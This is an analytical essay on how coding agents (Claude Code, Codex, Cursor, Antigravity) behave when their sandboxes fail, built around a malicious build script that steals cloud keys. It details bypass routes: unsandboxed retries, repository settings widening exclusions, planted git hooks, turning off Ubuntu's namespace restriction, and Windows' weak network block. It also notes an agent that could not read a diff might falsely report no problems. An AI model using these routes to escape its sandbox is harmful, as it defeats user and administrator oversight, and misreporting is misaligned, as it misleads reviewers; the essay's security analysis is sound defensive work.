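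According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, the sandbox is off by default. It runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2. On Linux and WSL2, it uses bubblewrap, socat and a seccomp filter that stops sandboxed commands from connecting to Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. If only the filter is missing, the sandbox starts without that protection, and the `/sandbox` panel shows that the filter is missing.

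By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds, but they can still read the cloud keys. A user can hide the credentials file from these commands, or have Claude Code show them a placeholder while a proxy puts the real key into approved requests. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user must name each one.

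These protections work only while the sandbox is running. If a user forbids Claude to read the keys, the rule applies to its file-reading tool with or without a sandbox, but only the sandbox enforces it on a program that `make test` starts.

### Fewer prompts for people who use it

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Prompts fell because an option called auto-allow let Claude Code run sandboxed commands without asking. Unlike SELinux and User Account Control, which interrupted people for the sake of security, this sandbox reduced interruptions, which gives developers a reason besides security to install a missing package that the sandbox needs.

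The figure comes from Anthropic's staff, who may have had better support and more uniform machines than most customers. It is a count of prompts, so it doesn't measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or how often the sandbox failed to start.

It also describes a configuration that is no longer the default. Since version 2.1.324, released in late 2026, auto-allow has been off unless the user turns it on. A user who turns on only the sandbox now gets its protection, but sandboxed commands still go through the ordinary permission settings.

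Based on that figure, a developer who does use auto-allow and used to see 100 prompts a week would see 16 with the sandbox working. If the sandbox failed to start, the developer would see 100 again, more than six times as many as with it working. The increase might alert the developer to the fault, but it might also encourage the habitual approval that Microsoft worried about with User Account Control.

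### The changes of March 2026

Before version 2.1.78, a developer could turn on the sandbox on a machine without bubblewrap and get no warning that it wasn't working. That version replaced the "silent sandbox disable" with a "visible startup warning", which the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.78* list as a security fix. It also corrected the panel that lists missing prerequisites, which had been showing Mac users the ones for Linux.

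By calling this a security fix, Anthropic treated the silence as the fault. Claude Code went on running commands without the sandbox.

Version 2.1.83, released on March 25, 2026, added the setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the setting makes Claude Code exit with an error, instead of running unprotected, when a user has turned on the sandbox but it can't start. The setting was off by default at release, and Anthropic's documentation still lists it as off.

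The warning probably still appears, although Anthropic doesn't mention it in the current settings reference. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, an undated guide to these settings, describes a warning. The guide lists auto-allow as on by default, so it describes a version older than 2.1.324. But Anthropic (2026) doesn't list removing the warning among the changes from August to November 10.

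Those notes do include two smaller changes to how Claude Code handles a missing sandbox. On October 14, Anthropic removed the `--sandbox` flag from `claude remote-control` because it "had no effect". Anyone who had relied on the flag had been running without a sandbox, unless their settings turned sandboxing on. Passing the flag now produces an error.

The second change, on October 22, applies when the sandbox is on but can't run. Commands that a user has excluded from the sandbox now need approval before writing to the paths on the sandbox's write list. Anthropic adds that "the unsandboxed fallback is refused there", but doesn't explain further. Outside this situation, Claude Code still generally runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start.

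### One missing package, three configurations

Suppose a developer copies their old settings, including the one that turns on the sandbox, to a new Linux laptop where Bubblewrap isn't installed. They then ask Claude Code to run `make test` in a stranger's repository.

With the default settings, Claude Code shows its warning and starts. It then handles `make test` under the ordinary permission settings, because auto-allow applies only to sandboxed commands. Losing the sandbox therefore doesn't by itself remove the approval step.

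But that step no longer always involves a person. Since September 28, 2026, interactive sessions have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has set another mode. In auto mode, a classifier checks in the background whether each action fits the user's request. The developer asked for the tests to be run, so the classifier may well approve running them unless it detects the malicious line in the build instructions. The developer would then see no prompt, and the startup warning would be the only sign that the sandbox was missing.

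With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code exits at startup, so the script doesn't run and the keys are safe. But the developer also can't ask about the code or have Claude edit a file, although neither task uses the sandbox. A developer who can't install bubblewrap may turn the setting off.

In the third configuration, the developer's employer turns on both the sandbox and `failIfUnavailable` through managed settings. Claude Code exits in the same way, but the developer can't change either setting. An administrator has to get the package onto the machine. The managed setting `bwrapPath` can direct Claude Code to a copy of bubblewrap that the organization supplies, which is useful on machines without internet access.

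Even with `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code keeps the session running instead of exiting if the sandbox passes the startup check but then fails to initialize. It refuses each sandboxed command, but the developer can still use Claude to read and edit code, so this is less disruptive than an exit. Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces might cause this on machines where bubblewrap is installed.

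Sessions on Anthropic's own servers are another exception. They can start with a warning and without the user's file and network rules, presumably because they aren't running on the user's computer.

Installing the right packages doesn't prevent every failure. Before version 2.1.304, a directory name such as `[user-id]` in the lists of readable and hidden paths stopped all sandboxed commands from starting on Linux, because Claude Code parsed the brackets as a pattern and the hyphen as a backwards range of letters. Web developers often use such names. A developer who hit the bug would probably have looked for a missing package and found nothing wrong.

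### When a working sandbox blocks a command

Now suppose that the sandbox starts normally but blocks the tests from writing to a cache in the home directory. Claude can then ask for an unsandboxed retry, using a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. Who approves the retry depends on the permission mode and on any rules that already allow the command. Anthropic's descriptions of the modes imply the following when no rule settles the matter:

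| Permission mode | Who approves an unsandboxed retry |
| :- | :- |
| `default` | The user |
| `acceptEdits` | The user, for most commands |
| `plan` | Usually the user |
| `auto` | The classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody; Claude Code denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody; Claude Code runs it |

Version 2.1.113, released on April 17, 2026, fixed a bug that let commands using this parameter run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt.

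Approving the retry runs the tests without any sandbox limits, while adding the cache directory to the sandbox's `allowWrite` list removes only the limit that blocked them.

A user or administrator can prevent these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Claude Code then ignores the parameter, and the user has to adjust the policy instead. Anthropic calls this strict sandbox mode.

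Some programs, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. The `excludedCommands` setting lists commands that always run outside the sandbox, even in strict mode. Like an antivirus exclusion, an entry lasts until someone removes it. Excluded commands still go through the ordinary permission settings.

Anthropic has kept these exceptions fairly narrow. If a user excludes `docker *`, which covers every Docker command, `docker build .` runs outside the sandbox, but `npm ci && docker build .` stays inside. Otherwise, the package installation would also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic still describes the list as "a convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends `allowWrite` when a program only needs to write to a specific location.

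### Why one setting leaves a gap

`failIfUnavailable` controls what happens when the sandbox can't start, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` controls what happens when a working sandbox blocks something. An administrator who sets only one still leaves commands a way to run without protection:

| `failIfUnavailable` | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | If the sandbox can't start | If the sandbox blocks a command |
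| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| False (default) | True (default) | Commands run unsandboxed | Claude can retry outside |
| True | True | Claude Code exits | Claude can retry outside |
| False | False | Commands run unsandboxed | The command stays blocked |
| True | False | Claude Code exits | The command stays blocked |

With only `failIfUnavailable` set, Claude Code does not start unless the sandbox passes its check, but individual commands can still run outside the sandbox. If the malicious `make test` tries to contact the attacker's server, the network rule blocks the connection and the command fails. To a user who just wants the tests to pass, this looks much like the failure caused by the cache. If the user approves a retry outside the sandbox, the script runs again with full network access.

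Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false on its own restricts unsandboxed commands only while the sandbox is running. On a laptop without bubblewrap, Claude Code still runs commands unsandboxed. This gap is less obvious because the name "strict sandbox mode" suggests that every command will run in a sandbox, and an administrator who tested the setting on a correctly configured machine would see no problem.

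Even with both settings on, the sandbox doesn't cover Claude's file tools, MCP servers or excluded commands. In September 2026, Anthropic also exempted commands that users type at Claude Code's `!` prompt, comparing them to commands typed in the user's own terminal. That seems reasonable, because the sandbox is meant to limit what the agent does.

### Settings that arrive with the code

Claude Code reads settings from several places, including the user's home directory, the organization's managed settings and a file inside the project. The project file helps teams by giving everyone who clones the repository the same configuration. But it also means that a stranger's repository can set some of the options for the program that is supposed to restrict its code.

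Claude Code combines the lists from these files, so a repository could add its own entries to the list of excluded commands even when an administrator required the sandbox. On September 24, 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code ignore the repository's entries in that case. Five days later, it also barred project settings from turning off or widening a sandbox that an administrator requires.

An administrator can require the sandbox in this sense by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false in managed settings. The setting therefore does more than stop retries, which is another reason not to rely on `failIfUnavailable` alone. Developers can still exclude commands in their own settings, and Anthropic provides no managed setting to prevent this. Developers have at least chosen those exceptions, but a cloned repository can add others they have never seen.

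Individual users had a similar problem. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's decision to forbid unsandboxed retries. The user's choice now takes precedence.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the location of the bubblewrap program, which Claude Code reads only from managed settings. If a repository could choose that program, it could supply a fake one that enforced nothing. These restrictions make it harder for an attacker to leave a machine unprotected.

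### Refusal on Windows machines

Anthropic's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. If an organization turns on both the sandbox and `failIfUnavailable` for every machine, Claude Code won't start for people who use Windows without WSL2.

Suppose a company has 100 developers, 20 of them on native Windows. Under this policy, the agent can't run on those 20 machines. If the company exempts them, the agent runs on them unprotected every working day. Complaints from developers can't lead to a fix until Anthropic supports sandboxing on native Windows.

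The company could move these developers to WSL2. That may suit someone who writes web services, but it is harder for someone who builds Windows applications and needs Windows tools. The developers may also have to give up another protection, since Microsoft advises against using Administrator Protection on machines that need WSL.

Another possibility is to let the Windows developers use Claude without shell commands. In August 2026, Anthropic added a `--restricted` option that by default removes the built-in tools for running commands and code, and limits the file tools to the project. The developers could still ask Claude to explain and edit code, but would have to run the tests themselves. They would lose much of what makes an agent useful, but far less than if Claude Code refused to start. Anthropic doesn't present the option as a substitute for the sandbox, and Claude Code doesn't switch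 to it when the sandbox fails.

### For and against the permissive default

The best argument for the current default is that it leaves the user's sandbox setting on, so once someone installs bubblewrap, the sandbox should work the next time Claude Code starts. A refusal could lead some users to turn the sandbox off and leave it off, which is the lasting override in the exposure model.

The default also suits teams whose members use different operating systems. A team can turn on the sandbox in its shared project settings, and colleagues on native Windows can still use Claude Code without it. If refusal were the default, one person who turned on the sandbox for the project could lock those colleagues out.

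Claude Code's users differ from the SELinux and Vista users who received a protection they hadn't asked for. Its sandbox is off by default, so the user, a teammate or an administrator must have turned it on. A developer who did so deliberately has shown some willingness to put effort into security, and would probably rather install a package than run strangers' code unprotected. Perhaps only a small share of these developers would give up on the sandbox if Claude Code refused to run without it.

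The permissive default was also easier to defend when losing the sandbox usually meant that a person approved each command. Now that most interactive sessions start in auto mode, a developer who misses the warning may work all day without seeing an approval prompt. The default is even harder to defend for unattended sessions, such as a nightly job that asks Claude to update dependencies, because nobody may be watching when the warning appears. If Claude Code exited instead, the job would fail, and its maintainer would have a reason to find out why and could often repair the machine.

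Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the numbers needed to settle the question: how many sessions start with the sandbox enabled but unavailable, how long it stays unavailable on each machine, and how many people turn on `failIfUnavailable` and then turn it off after an error.

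## Codex: a chain of weaker sandboxes, then a warning

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns its sandbox on by default, so a missing prerequisite can affect people who never chose to use it. On Linux, Codex uses a bundled copy of bubblewrap if the machine has none, and if the sandbox still can't start, the command doesn't run. On Windows, Codex can fall back to a weaker sandbox.

### Three modes and a separate approval policy

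According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets technical limits on commands, and a separate approval policy decides when Codex must ask before going beyond them. The sandbox has three modes:

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do |
| :- | :- |
| `read-only` | Read files, but not edit them or run commands without approval |
| `workspace-write` (default) | Read files, edit the project and run routine commands |
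| `danger-full-access` | Run commands with no file or network limits |

Under the approval policy `on-request`, Codex asks for approval only when it needs to leave the sandbox. Under `untrusted`, it asks before any command outside a trusted set, and under `never`, it doesn't ask at all. Combining `never` with `workspace-write` removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox. Combining `never` with `danger-full-access` gives full-access mode.

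In `workspace-write`, the malicious `make test` runs without a prompt. It can read the cloud keys, because Codex lets commands read files almost anywhere, but it has no internet access unless the user allows it. The user can also make the credentials file unreadable.

A session could also lose its mode when the sandbox worked correctly. Until November 2026, a `read-only` session could gain write access to the project when a user resumed it with `codex exec`, if write access was the configured default. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026) reproduces the description of the fix.

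### A fallback that lasted eleven hours

In late 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Landlock could make the project writable and the rest of the disk read-only, but it couldn't protect a folder inside the writable project. A malicious script could therefore write to `.git/hooks/pre-commit`, which Git runs at the next commit. If the developer commits from an ordinary terminal, the hook runs outside the sandbox and can send the keys over the network.

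On January 14, 2026, an OpenAI developer closed this gap with read-only mounts over sensitive folders such as `.git`. The mounts needed a user namespace, so sandbox setup failed on machines that didn't allow one. About 14 hours later, the same developer made Codex skip the mounts on those machines and apply Landlock alone (viyatb-oai, 2026, *Commit graph*). The description of pull request 9250, which made this change, mentions no warning to the user.

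The fallback kept the network block and the ban on writing outside the project, so `make test` still couldn't send the keys itself. It lost only the protection against planted hooks, a protection nobody had two days earlier. That seems a reasonable trade-off, though users had no obvious way to tell which version was running. About eleven hours later, viyatb-oai removed the mounts for everyone, so machines with working namespaces lost the protection too.

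In February, OpenAI's developers added bubblewrap as an option. It makes the whole file system read-only, then makes the project writable, except for `.git` and `.codex` (Codex's settings folder), which it makes read-only again. OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support* also describes an "internal retry" for containers that don't allow a fresh `/proc`, the directory in which Linux lists running processes. Codex then starts the sandbox without a fresh `/proc`, which may let a command see processes outside the sandbox. The description doesn't mention a warning here either.

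Bubblewrap became the default on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026). Landlock remained available through the setting `use_legacy_landlock`, but Codex no longer switched to it automatically.

### When the bundled copy failed

OpenAI had compiled its own copy of bubblewrap into Codex so that users wouldn't need to install the package. This copy failed on some Ubuntu machines where the system's `bwrap` worked, because Ubuntu's AppArmor profile allows user namespaces for the program at `/usr/bin/bwrap` and the bundled copy was somewhere else. On March 17, Codex switched to the system's copy where one was installed, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026). It kept the bundled copy for machines without the package and added a startup warning for when that copy is used.

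A second fault affected older Linux distributions, whose `bwrap` lacked an option that Codex used. The pull request *fix* (bolinfest, 2026) first proposed making Landlock the default again. An automated review by Codex found that this would make `.git` and `.codex` writable and cut off sessions that send their network traffic through a proxy. Bolinfest then kept bubblewrap and had Codex use the bundled copy on those machines. One reviewer asked whether anyone had tested this on the older systems, since the bundled copy had just failed on Ubuntu. By April, Codex was using the system's old `bwrap` without the missing option.

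The bundled copy doesn't weaken the sandbox if it starts, so switching to it is safer than switching to Landlock. But both copies need a user namespace, so neither will start on a machine that denies user namespaces to every program.

On April 6, viyatb-oai added a check for this case. Codex now tests at startup whether the system's `bwrap` can create a namespace, and warns the user if it can't, according to OpenAI's *codex-core* (2026). Codex doesn't show the warning in `danger-full-access` mode, where it doesn't use the sandbox. A developer who switches to that mode because of the fault therefore stops seeing the warning and can't tell from it when an update has fixed the fault. In the exposure model, this is how a developer can leave the sandbox off long after a brief fault has ended.

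Codex supported WSL1 through version 0.114. From 0.115, shell commands there failed with a technical error because Codex had moved to bubblewrap, which doesn't run on WSL1. A later version of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes a change made on April 12. Codex now rejects these commands before calling `bwrap` and tells the user that WSL1 isn't supported. The commands still don't run, but the message saves users from looking for a missing package.

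The Linux behavior in these documents is:

| Situation | What Codex does | What the user loses | Notice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `bwrap` is missing | Uses the bundled copy | Nothing, if it starts | Startup warning |
| A container forbids a fresh `/proc` | Starts the sandbox without it | Some separation from other processes | None described |
| Bubblewrap can't create a namespace | Sandboxed commands fail | Use of those commands | Startup warning and an error |
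| The machine runs WSL1 | Rejects sandboxed commands | Use of those commands | An error naming the cause |
| The user chooses legacy Landlock | Applies Landlock and seccomp | Read-only `.git` and `.codex` | The user made the choice |

Unlike Claude Code's default, none of these responses runs a command without any sandbox. Codex also keeps the session open when a command fails, so the user can still ask the agent to explain the error.

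### Whether Landlock weakens silently

When a user chooses legacy Landlock, Codex uses Landlock's "best effort" setting, which applies whatever restrictions the kernel supports. Kernels older than 5.13 have no Landlock. *Platform Isolation*, OpenOxide's technical comparison of coding agents, quotes Codex's code and concludes that Codex continues silently on these kernels with less isolation.

The quoted code doesn't establish that. When a program applies its restrictions, the Landlock library reports whether the kernel enforced all, some or none of them, and the program can stop if none were enforced. OpenOxide's quotation ends before this step. The January commit mentions an error called `LandlockRestrict`, so Codex does stop in at least some cases where it can't apply the rules. I therefore doubt that the complete absence of Landlock goes undetected.

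Partial weakening is more likely. Salaün lists truncation (cutting a file short) among the actions Landlock can restrict, but the first versions couldn't restrict it. On a kernel with one of those versions, a command might be able to empty a file outside the project even though it couldn't write new contents. The "best effort" setting permits this, and the user would have no reason to suspect it.

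Seccomp enforces the network block independently of Landlock. If Landlock enforced nothing, `make test` could damage the developer's files but would still have trouble sending the keys over the network.

### Rules that Codex won't weaken

Codex is stricter when a user has asked for a particular restriction. Suppose a developer makes every `.env` file, where programs often keep passwords, unreadable to commands. On Linux, Codex has to find those files before it can hide them. It uses the search tool `rg`, or a built-in search if `rg` isn't installed. If `rg` is installed but fails, Codex doesn't start the sandbox, because some of those files might still be readable. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes this as failing closed "instead of silently omitting deny-read masks".

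Legacy Landlock can't enforce some of these detailed rules. If a user forces Codex to use legacy Landlock with one of those rules, Codex rejects the configuration.

One needlessly strict check stopped Codex's sandbox from starting if the user's list of writable folders included one that didn't exist. People who shared one configuration between Windows and Linux often had such folders in it. On March 17, OpenAI's developers made Codex skip missing folders instead. This gives commands no extra access, because Codex was only going to make those folders writable.

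Codex is more lenient about some protections it adds itself. Since October 2026, it can give certain commands on remote machines placeholders instead of real credentials, and a proxy inserts the real ones into approved requests. If the command's shell doesn't support this, Codex warns the user and runs the command with the real credentials, according to Navigara. Even if the sandbox is working, a script doesn't need to find a credentials file if the key is already in its environment.

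### One start on Ubuntu 24.04

Suppose a developer installs Codex on Ubuntu 24.04 without the `bubblewrap` package and asks it to run `make test` with the default settings.

1. Codex looks for `bwrap` in the system's usual program folders. It ignores any copy in the current project, presumably so that a repository can't supply a fake one.
2. It finds none, warns the developer and selects the bundled copy.
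3. The developer asks for the tests. Codex doesn't need approval for a routine command in the sandbox, so it starts the bundled `bwrap`.
4. The bundled copy tries to set up a user namespace. No AppArmor profile covers it, so Ubuntu blocks the setup, and `bwrap` exits with an error such as "setting up uid map: Permission denied".
5. `make test` never starts, and the keys are safe.

The approval policy then determines what happens to the failed command. Under `on-request`, Codex can ask to run it outside the sandbox. If the developer agrees, the script reads the keys and sends them. A comment in the February code describes a "retry without sandbox on denial", which needs no second approval if Codex has stored an earlier one. It is unclear from the comment whether Codex counts a failed start as a denial. If so, Codex is wrongly treating a sandbox that can't start like one that has blocked a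 single command.

Under `never`, Codex doesn't prompt the user, so the command fails. That protects the keys, but an unattended job can produce misleading results. If Codex can't run `git diff` during a code review, it might report no problems because it never read the changes. A script that runs such reviews should check that the commands worked.

Alazhari had a similar failure with Codex in a Docker container on Ubuntu 24.04. The error message suggested a Debian kernel setting as the fix, but AppArmor was the cause. Codex also couldn't edit files, because it applies patches through the sandbox. Claude Code's file tools don't depend on its sandbox, so a Codex user loses more when the same prerequisite is missing and has a stronger reason to choose full access.

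### Turning off one protection to start another

An apparently older version of OpenAI's *Sandbox* gave people in this position one command beyond installing the package:

`sudo sysctl -w kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns=0`

This command turns off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces for every program on the machine so that Codex's sandbox can start. The page described this as a way to "enable it" and didn't mention the security risk, so a reader could easily think the command turned a protection on.

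This trade-off is still better than giving the agent full access, but Launchpad's *edubuntu-bugs team mailing list archive* includes advice to avoid it where possible.

Turning it off may also weaken the sandbox that the user is trying to start. A command inside the sandbox could try to create another user namespace and use it to attack the kernel, and could escape if the attack worked. The AppArmor profile for `bwrap` makes this harder by denying root's powers to commands inside the sandbox.

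OpenAI now recommends trying the profile first, and suggests the system-wide setting only if the profile is unavailable or doesn't solve the problem. On Ubuntu 25.04, installing `bubblewrap` should be enough, because the system already includes the profile. On 24.04, the user may also need to install two AppArmor packages, copy the profile into place and load it.

The quick fix lasts only until the next restart, when the sandbox fails again with the same error. Users might then make the setting permanent in a configuration file, and the restriction would stay off even if they later removed Codex.

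Bundling `bwrap` doesn't avoid the choice. According to the advice on Launchpad, if users can unpack a program anywhere, its copy of `bwrap` will work only with the restriction off.

The quick fix is easier to defend on a temporary machine. A pull request for OpenAI's GitHub Action, which runs Codex in automated jobs, describes turning off Ubuntu's restriction on the Linux machines that GitHub provides. GitHub discards each machine after the job, so nobody has to remember to turn the restriction back on. A successful kernel attack could still reach any secrets that the job uses.

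### Windows before and after the sandbox

When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on native Windows. He writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or choose full access. OpenAI built its own sandbox because none of Windows' isolation tools suited an agent that runs whatever programs a developer uses.

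The first version, called "unelevated", didn't require administrator rights. Windows gave each command a restricted token that allowed writing only in chosen folders. The network block, which Wiesen calls "advisory", was much weaker. Codex set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and put fake versions of `ssh` and `scp` ahead of the real ones. This stopped tools that obeyed those settings, but any program could ignore them and open a connection directly.

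The newer "elevated" sandbox runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks that account's internet access. Codex needs administrator approval to set this up. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, setup can fail if company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes, or if the user declines the User Account Control prompt. Codex can then switch to the unelevated sandbox. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide has an entry for users who notice the switch, but it doesn't describe how Codex tells them.

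This fallback gives up reliable network blocking, the protection that matters most for the cloud keys. Both sandboxes let `make test` read the key file by default, but the elevated sandbox's firewall stops the script from sending it anywhere. A few lines of Python can get past the unelevated sandbox's network block. The short-lived Linux fallback of January 2026 was safer in this respect because seccomp still blocked the connection.

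A careful user who declines an unexpected request for administrator rights, as security advice often recommends, may end up with the weaker sandbox. It would help if Codex explained what the user loses by refusing before the prompt appears.

OpenAI describes the unelevated sandbox as a way to keep working while someone investigates the fault. On a company laptop, the fault may last as long as the policy that causes it. Commit messages in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026) describe a setting, `allowed_sandbox_implementations`, that restricts which of the two sandboxes Codex may use. An organization that allows only the elevated sandbox should first check that it works on every machine, or some developers may have no sandbox that Codex is allowed to use.

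On Windows, Codex does refuse to run sandboxed commands when it can't enforce a user's file rules. As of April 2026, it couldn't enforce rules that made particular files unreadable inside an otherwise readable folder. A developer who hid the credentials file with such a rule would be unable to run the tests in the sandbox, although the same rule would work on Linux. Removing the rule would let the tests run, but it would also make the keys readable again.

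In September 2026, OpenAI's developers added another Windows sandbox, MXC, for machines that support it. If a user explicitly selects MXC and it isn't available, commands fail. A separate setting, `prefer_mxc`, uses MXC where possible and otherwise keeps the sandbox the user had already configured. According to Navigara, Codex doesn't switch sandboxes when a command fails, so a malicious build script can't get a weaker sandbox by deliberately failing.

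## Cursor and Antigravity: broken sandboxes and advice to turn them off

When Codex can't sandbox a command on Linux, the command fails. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is supposed to ask the user instead. In 2026, Cursor hung or showed a misleading error for some users, and its staff told some of them to turn the sandbox off. Users of Antigravity, a similar editor from Google, had much the same problems.

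### Asking for approval instead

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the Linux sandbox needs user namespaces and kernel 6.2 or later with Landlock. On a kernel that doesn't qualify, Cursor "falls back to asking for approval before running commands".

A developer on such a machine can keep working, which they couldn't do if the tool refused to run. `make test` doesn't start until they approve it, so they could read the build instructions first. Once they approve it, the script runs with all their access.

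Cursor's sandbox would have only partly limited that access. By default, sandboxed commands can read the cloud keys but can contact only listed domains. The list includes GitHub and Google's APIs, so a script might still be able to upload the keys to an attacker's account there. Since October 2026, users have been able to hide most files outside the project from sandboxed commands.

With the fallback, the developer gets more approval prompts. If an agent runs 30 commands in an afternoon that would normally run in the sandbox, approving them at ten seconds each takes five minutes. The developer also has to stay at the computer, because the agent waits for every answer.

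Cursor's developers built the sandbox partly to keep users from putting very broad commands on their allowlists, the lists of commands that run without approval. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the sandbox for Macs, reports that users had been allowlisting commands such as `zsh`, a shell that can run almost anything. When the sandbox cannot start and Cursor asks for approval instead, a user tired of the prompts may allowlist `make` in the same way. `make` would then keep running outside the sandbox even after the fault was fixed, because Cursor runs allowlisted commands immediately and sends only the others to the sandbox.

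As in Claude Code's auto mode, approval doesn't always come from a person. In Auto-review, Cursor's recommended default since May 2026, a classifier decides whether to allow calls that can't use the sandbox. The user sees a prompt only if the classifier blocks a call and the agent still tries to make it. The documentation doesn't explain how Auto-review works with the rule for old kernels.

The classifier may judge `make test` more accurately than a hurried user would. According to the November 2026 version of Cursor's *Run Modes*, it can read files on the machine, including a script that a command runs, so it might find the line that steals the keys. Cursor warns that the classifier also makes mistakes.

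### A message on Macs and a missing option on Ubuntu

Macs should rarely need the fallback, since Seatbelt comes with macOS. But in early 2026 some Mac users kept getting the message "Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session", mostly in Cursor's command-line agent. A staff member replied that this was a known issue and that users could still approve commands. The fallback was close to the documented behavior, and users could see that they had lost the sandbox.

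Users found it harder to tell when the sandbox was working again. In *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, one user reports that an update fixed the problem. Another had to restart the terminal program before the message disappeared. That user then asked the agent to write a file to the home directory and chose "auto-run in sandbox" at the prompt, and the command created the file. The sandbox should have blocked this, unless choosing that option counted as permission. Cursor now sets the variable `CURSOR_SANDBOX` inside the sandbox, so users can check whether a command is running there by having the agent print the variable.

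Another user, on Ubuntu, found that the sandbox option was missing from the menu, although the same version on a Mac had it. Staff called this expected behavior. Cursor shows the option only if the sandbox passes a test called a preflight check. That prevents people from choosing a mode that won't work, but someone without a Mac for comparison might never learn that a sandbox exists. Cursor could show the option greyed out, with the reason beside it.

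The cause was Cursor's own AppArmor profile, in which the line permitting user namespaces was commented out. In *Agent CLI*, a staff member says this was done for compatibility with AppArmor versions before 4.0. A program with an enforced profile can do only what the profile permits, so the sandbox failed even though Ubuntu's general restriction was off on this machine. According to *Sandbox option is missing in Auto-run mode on Ubuntu*, the user had Cursor's agent diagnose the fault, then restored the line and turned the sandbox on.

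Other users may have lost the sandbox without notice. A report on version 2.5.26, *Cursor-sandbox-remote AppArmor profile missing abi declaration and network rule*, describes a remote Ubuntu server where the preflight check failed silently and Cursor ran every command unsandboxed. The report doesn't mention whether Cursor still asked for approval, so Cursor may have used its documented fallback without showing a message. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents' sandboxes may also fall back silently inside containers.

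### A warning that named the wrong cause

In late February 2026, many Linux users of Cursor began seeing a popup message that the terminal sandbox could not start, possibly because of AppArmor. One of them was running Arch Linux with AppArmor disabled.

*Terminal Sandbox Issue Linux* shows how this misled people. Staff first suggested a new AppArmor profile and a change that made the sandbox's helper program run as root. A user tried both and found that the second caused a new error. Staff then agreed that on some machines the helper was inheriting a restriction from Cursor itself, a problem users couldn't fix. On others, the incomplete profile was at fault. In August, Rie (2026), a staff member, confirmed in *Critical* that Cursor showed the same popup after any failed preflight check on a recent kernel, without checking AppArmor.

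Staff also suggested a quicker workaround, turning off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces for every program, which they described as "less secure" in *AppArmor cursor-sandbox profile incomplete on Linux*. One user of Zorin OS, which is based on Ubuntu, reported that it worked. But at least two other users posted that the sandbox still failed with the restriction already off, so on machines like theirs the workaround removes a system-wide protection without fixing the sandbox.

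Another user put Cursor's own profile into complain mode, AppArmor's equivalent of SELinux's permissive mode, and the popup stopped. This gives up much less protection, because it lifts AppArmor's limits only from the sandbox helper and the commands it starts.

Staff announced improvements in version 2.6 and later wrote in *Terminal Sandbox Issue Linux* that the fix should already be out. But a user still had to edit the profile by hand in version 2.6.22, from the end of March.

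Cursor's updates also undid users' repairs by restoring the faulty profile. In *Shell Sandbox preflight fails (Exit 101)*, a Debian user fixed the profile after upgrading to 2.6.13, then had to fix it again after 2.6.14 and 2.6.18. Staff suggested locking the file so that updates couldn't replace it. That would also block a corrected profile, and another user warned that locking it could leave the package half-installed.

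People can also blame a visible sandbox error for a problem it didn't cause. The user Rie was answering couldn't use the agent in a Linux virtual machine, where both of Cursor's Linux sandboxes had failed. Rie asked the user to turn the sandbox off, but the user couldn't find the setting, because Cursor hides it when the preflight check fails. Turning off the sandbox would not have fixed the agent, which was stuck because the process that runs Cursor's extensions kept crashing on a certificate error.

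### Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9

Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and Rocky Linux 9, a free rebuild of it, use kernel 5.14. This is below Cursor's minimum, so their users should get approval prompts. In summer 2026, the user who wrote *Linux terminal sandbox always fails preflight on RHEL 9 / Rocky 9* got no prompts, and every command seemed to hang. The report reconstructs what happened:

1. Cursor tried Landlock, which this machine's kernel didn't have.
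2. It then tried bubblewrap, which ran normally on its own.
3. Cursor asked bubblewrap to mount a file of trusted certificates at `/etc/ssl/cert.pem`. On Red Hat systems this path is a symbolic link, a pointer to a file stored elsewhere. Bubblewrap can't mount a file on top of a symbolic link, so it stopped with an error.
4. Cursor didn't run the command. It returned no exit status, the number that normally shows whether a command succeeded.

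The user repeated the third step without Cursor. The mount failed on the link but succeeded on the real file, which is strong evidence for this explanation. The report's claim that the bug makes the sandbox unusable on every Fedora machine is probably too broad, because a machine with a recent kernel and working Landlock wouldn't need bubblewrap.

No command ran on this machine, so the keys would have been safe from `make test`. Cursor in effect refused to run, but without the error message that makes a refusal useful. The user needed a long debugging session to discover that the sandbox, not the shell, was at fault. A user with a remote Amazon server describes a similar hang in *Cursor sandbox cant establish userns network*.

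It's unclear why Cursor didn't fall back to approval prompts. Perhaps its startup check passed and the sandbox failed only when Cursor applied the full policy to a command. That would explain why the user could still find the setting for turning sandboxing off, since, going by Rie's explanation, Cursor shows it only after a successful check. Or Cursor may have checked the wrong computer, since the user was working over a remote connection. Nobody in the thread confirms either explanation.

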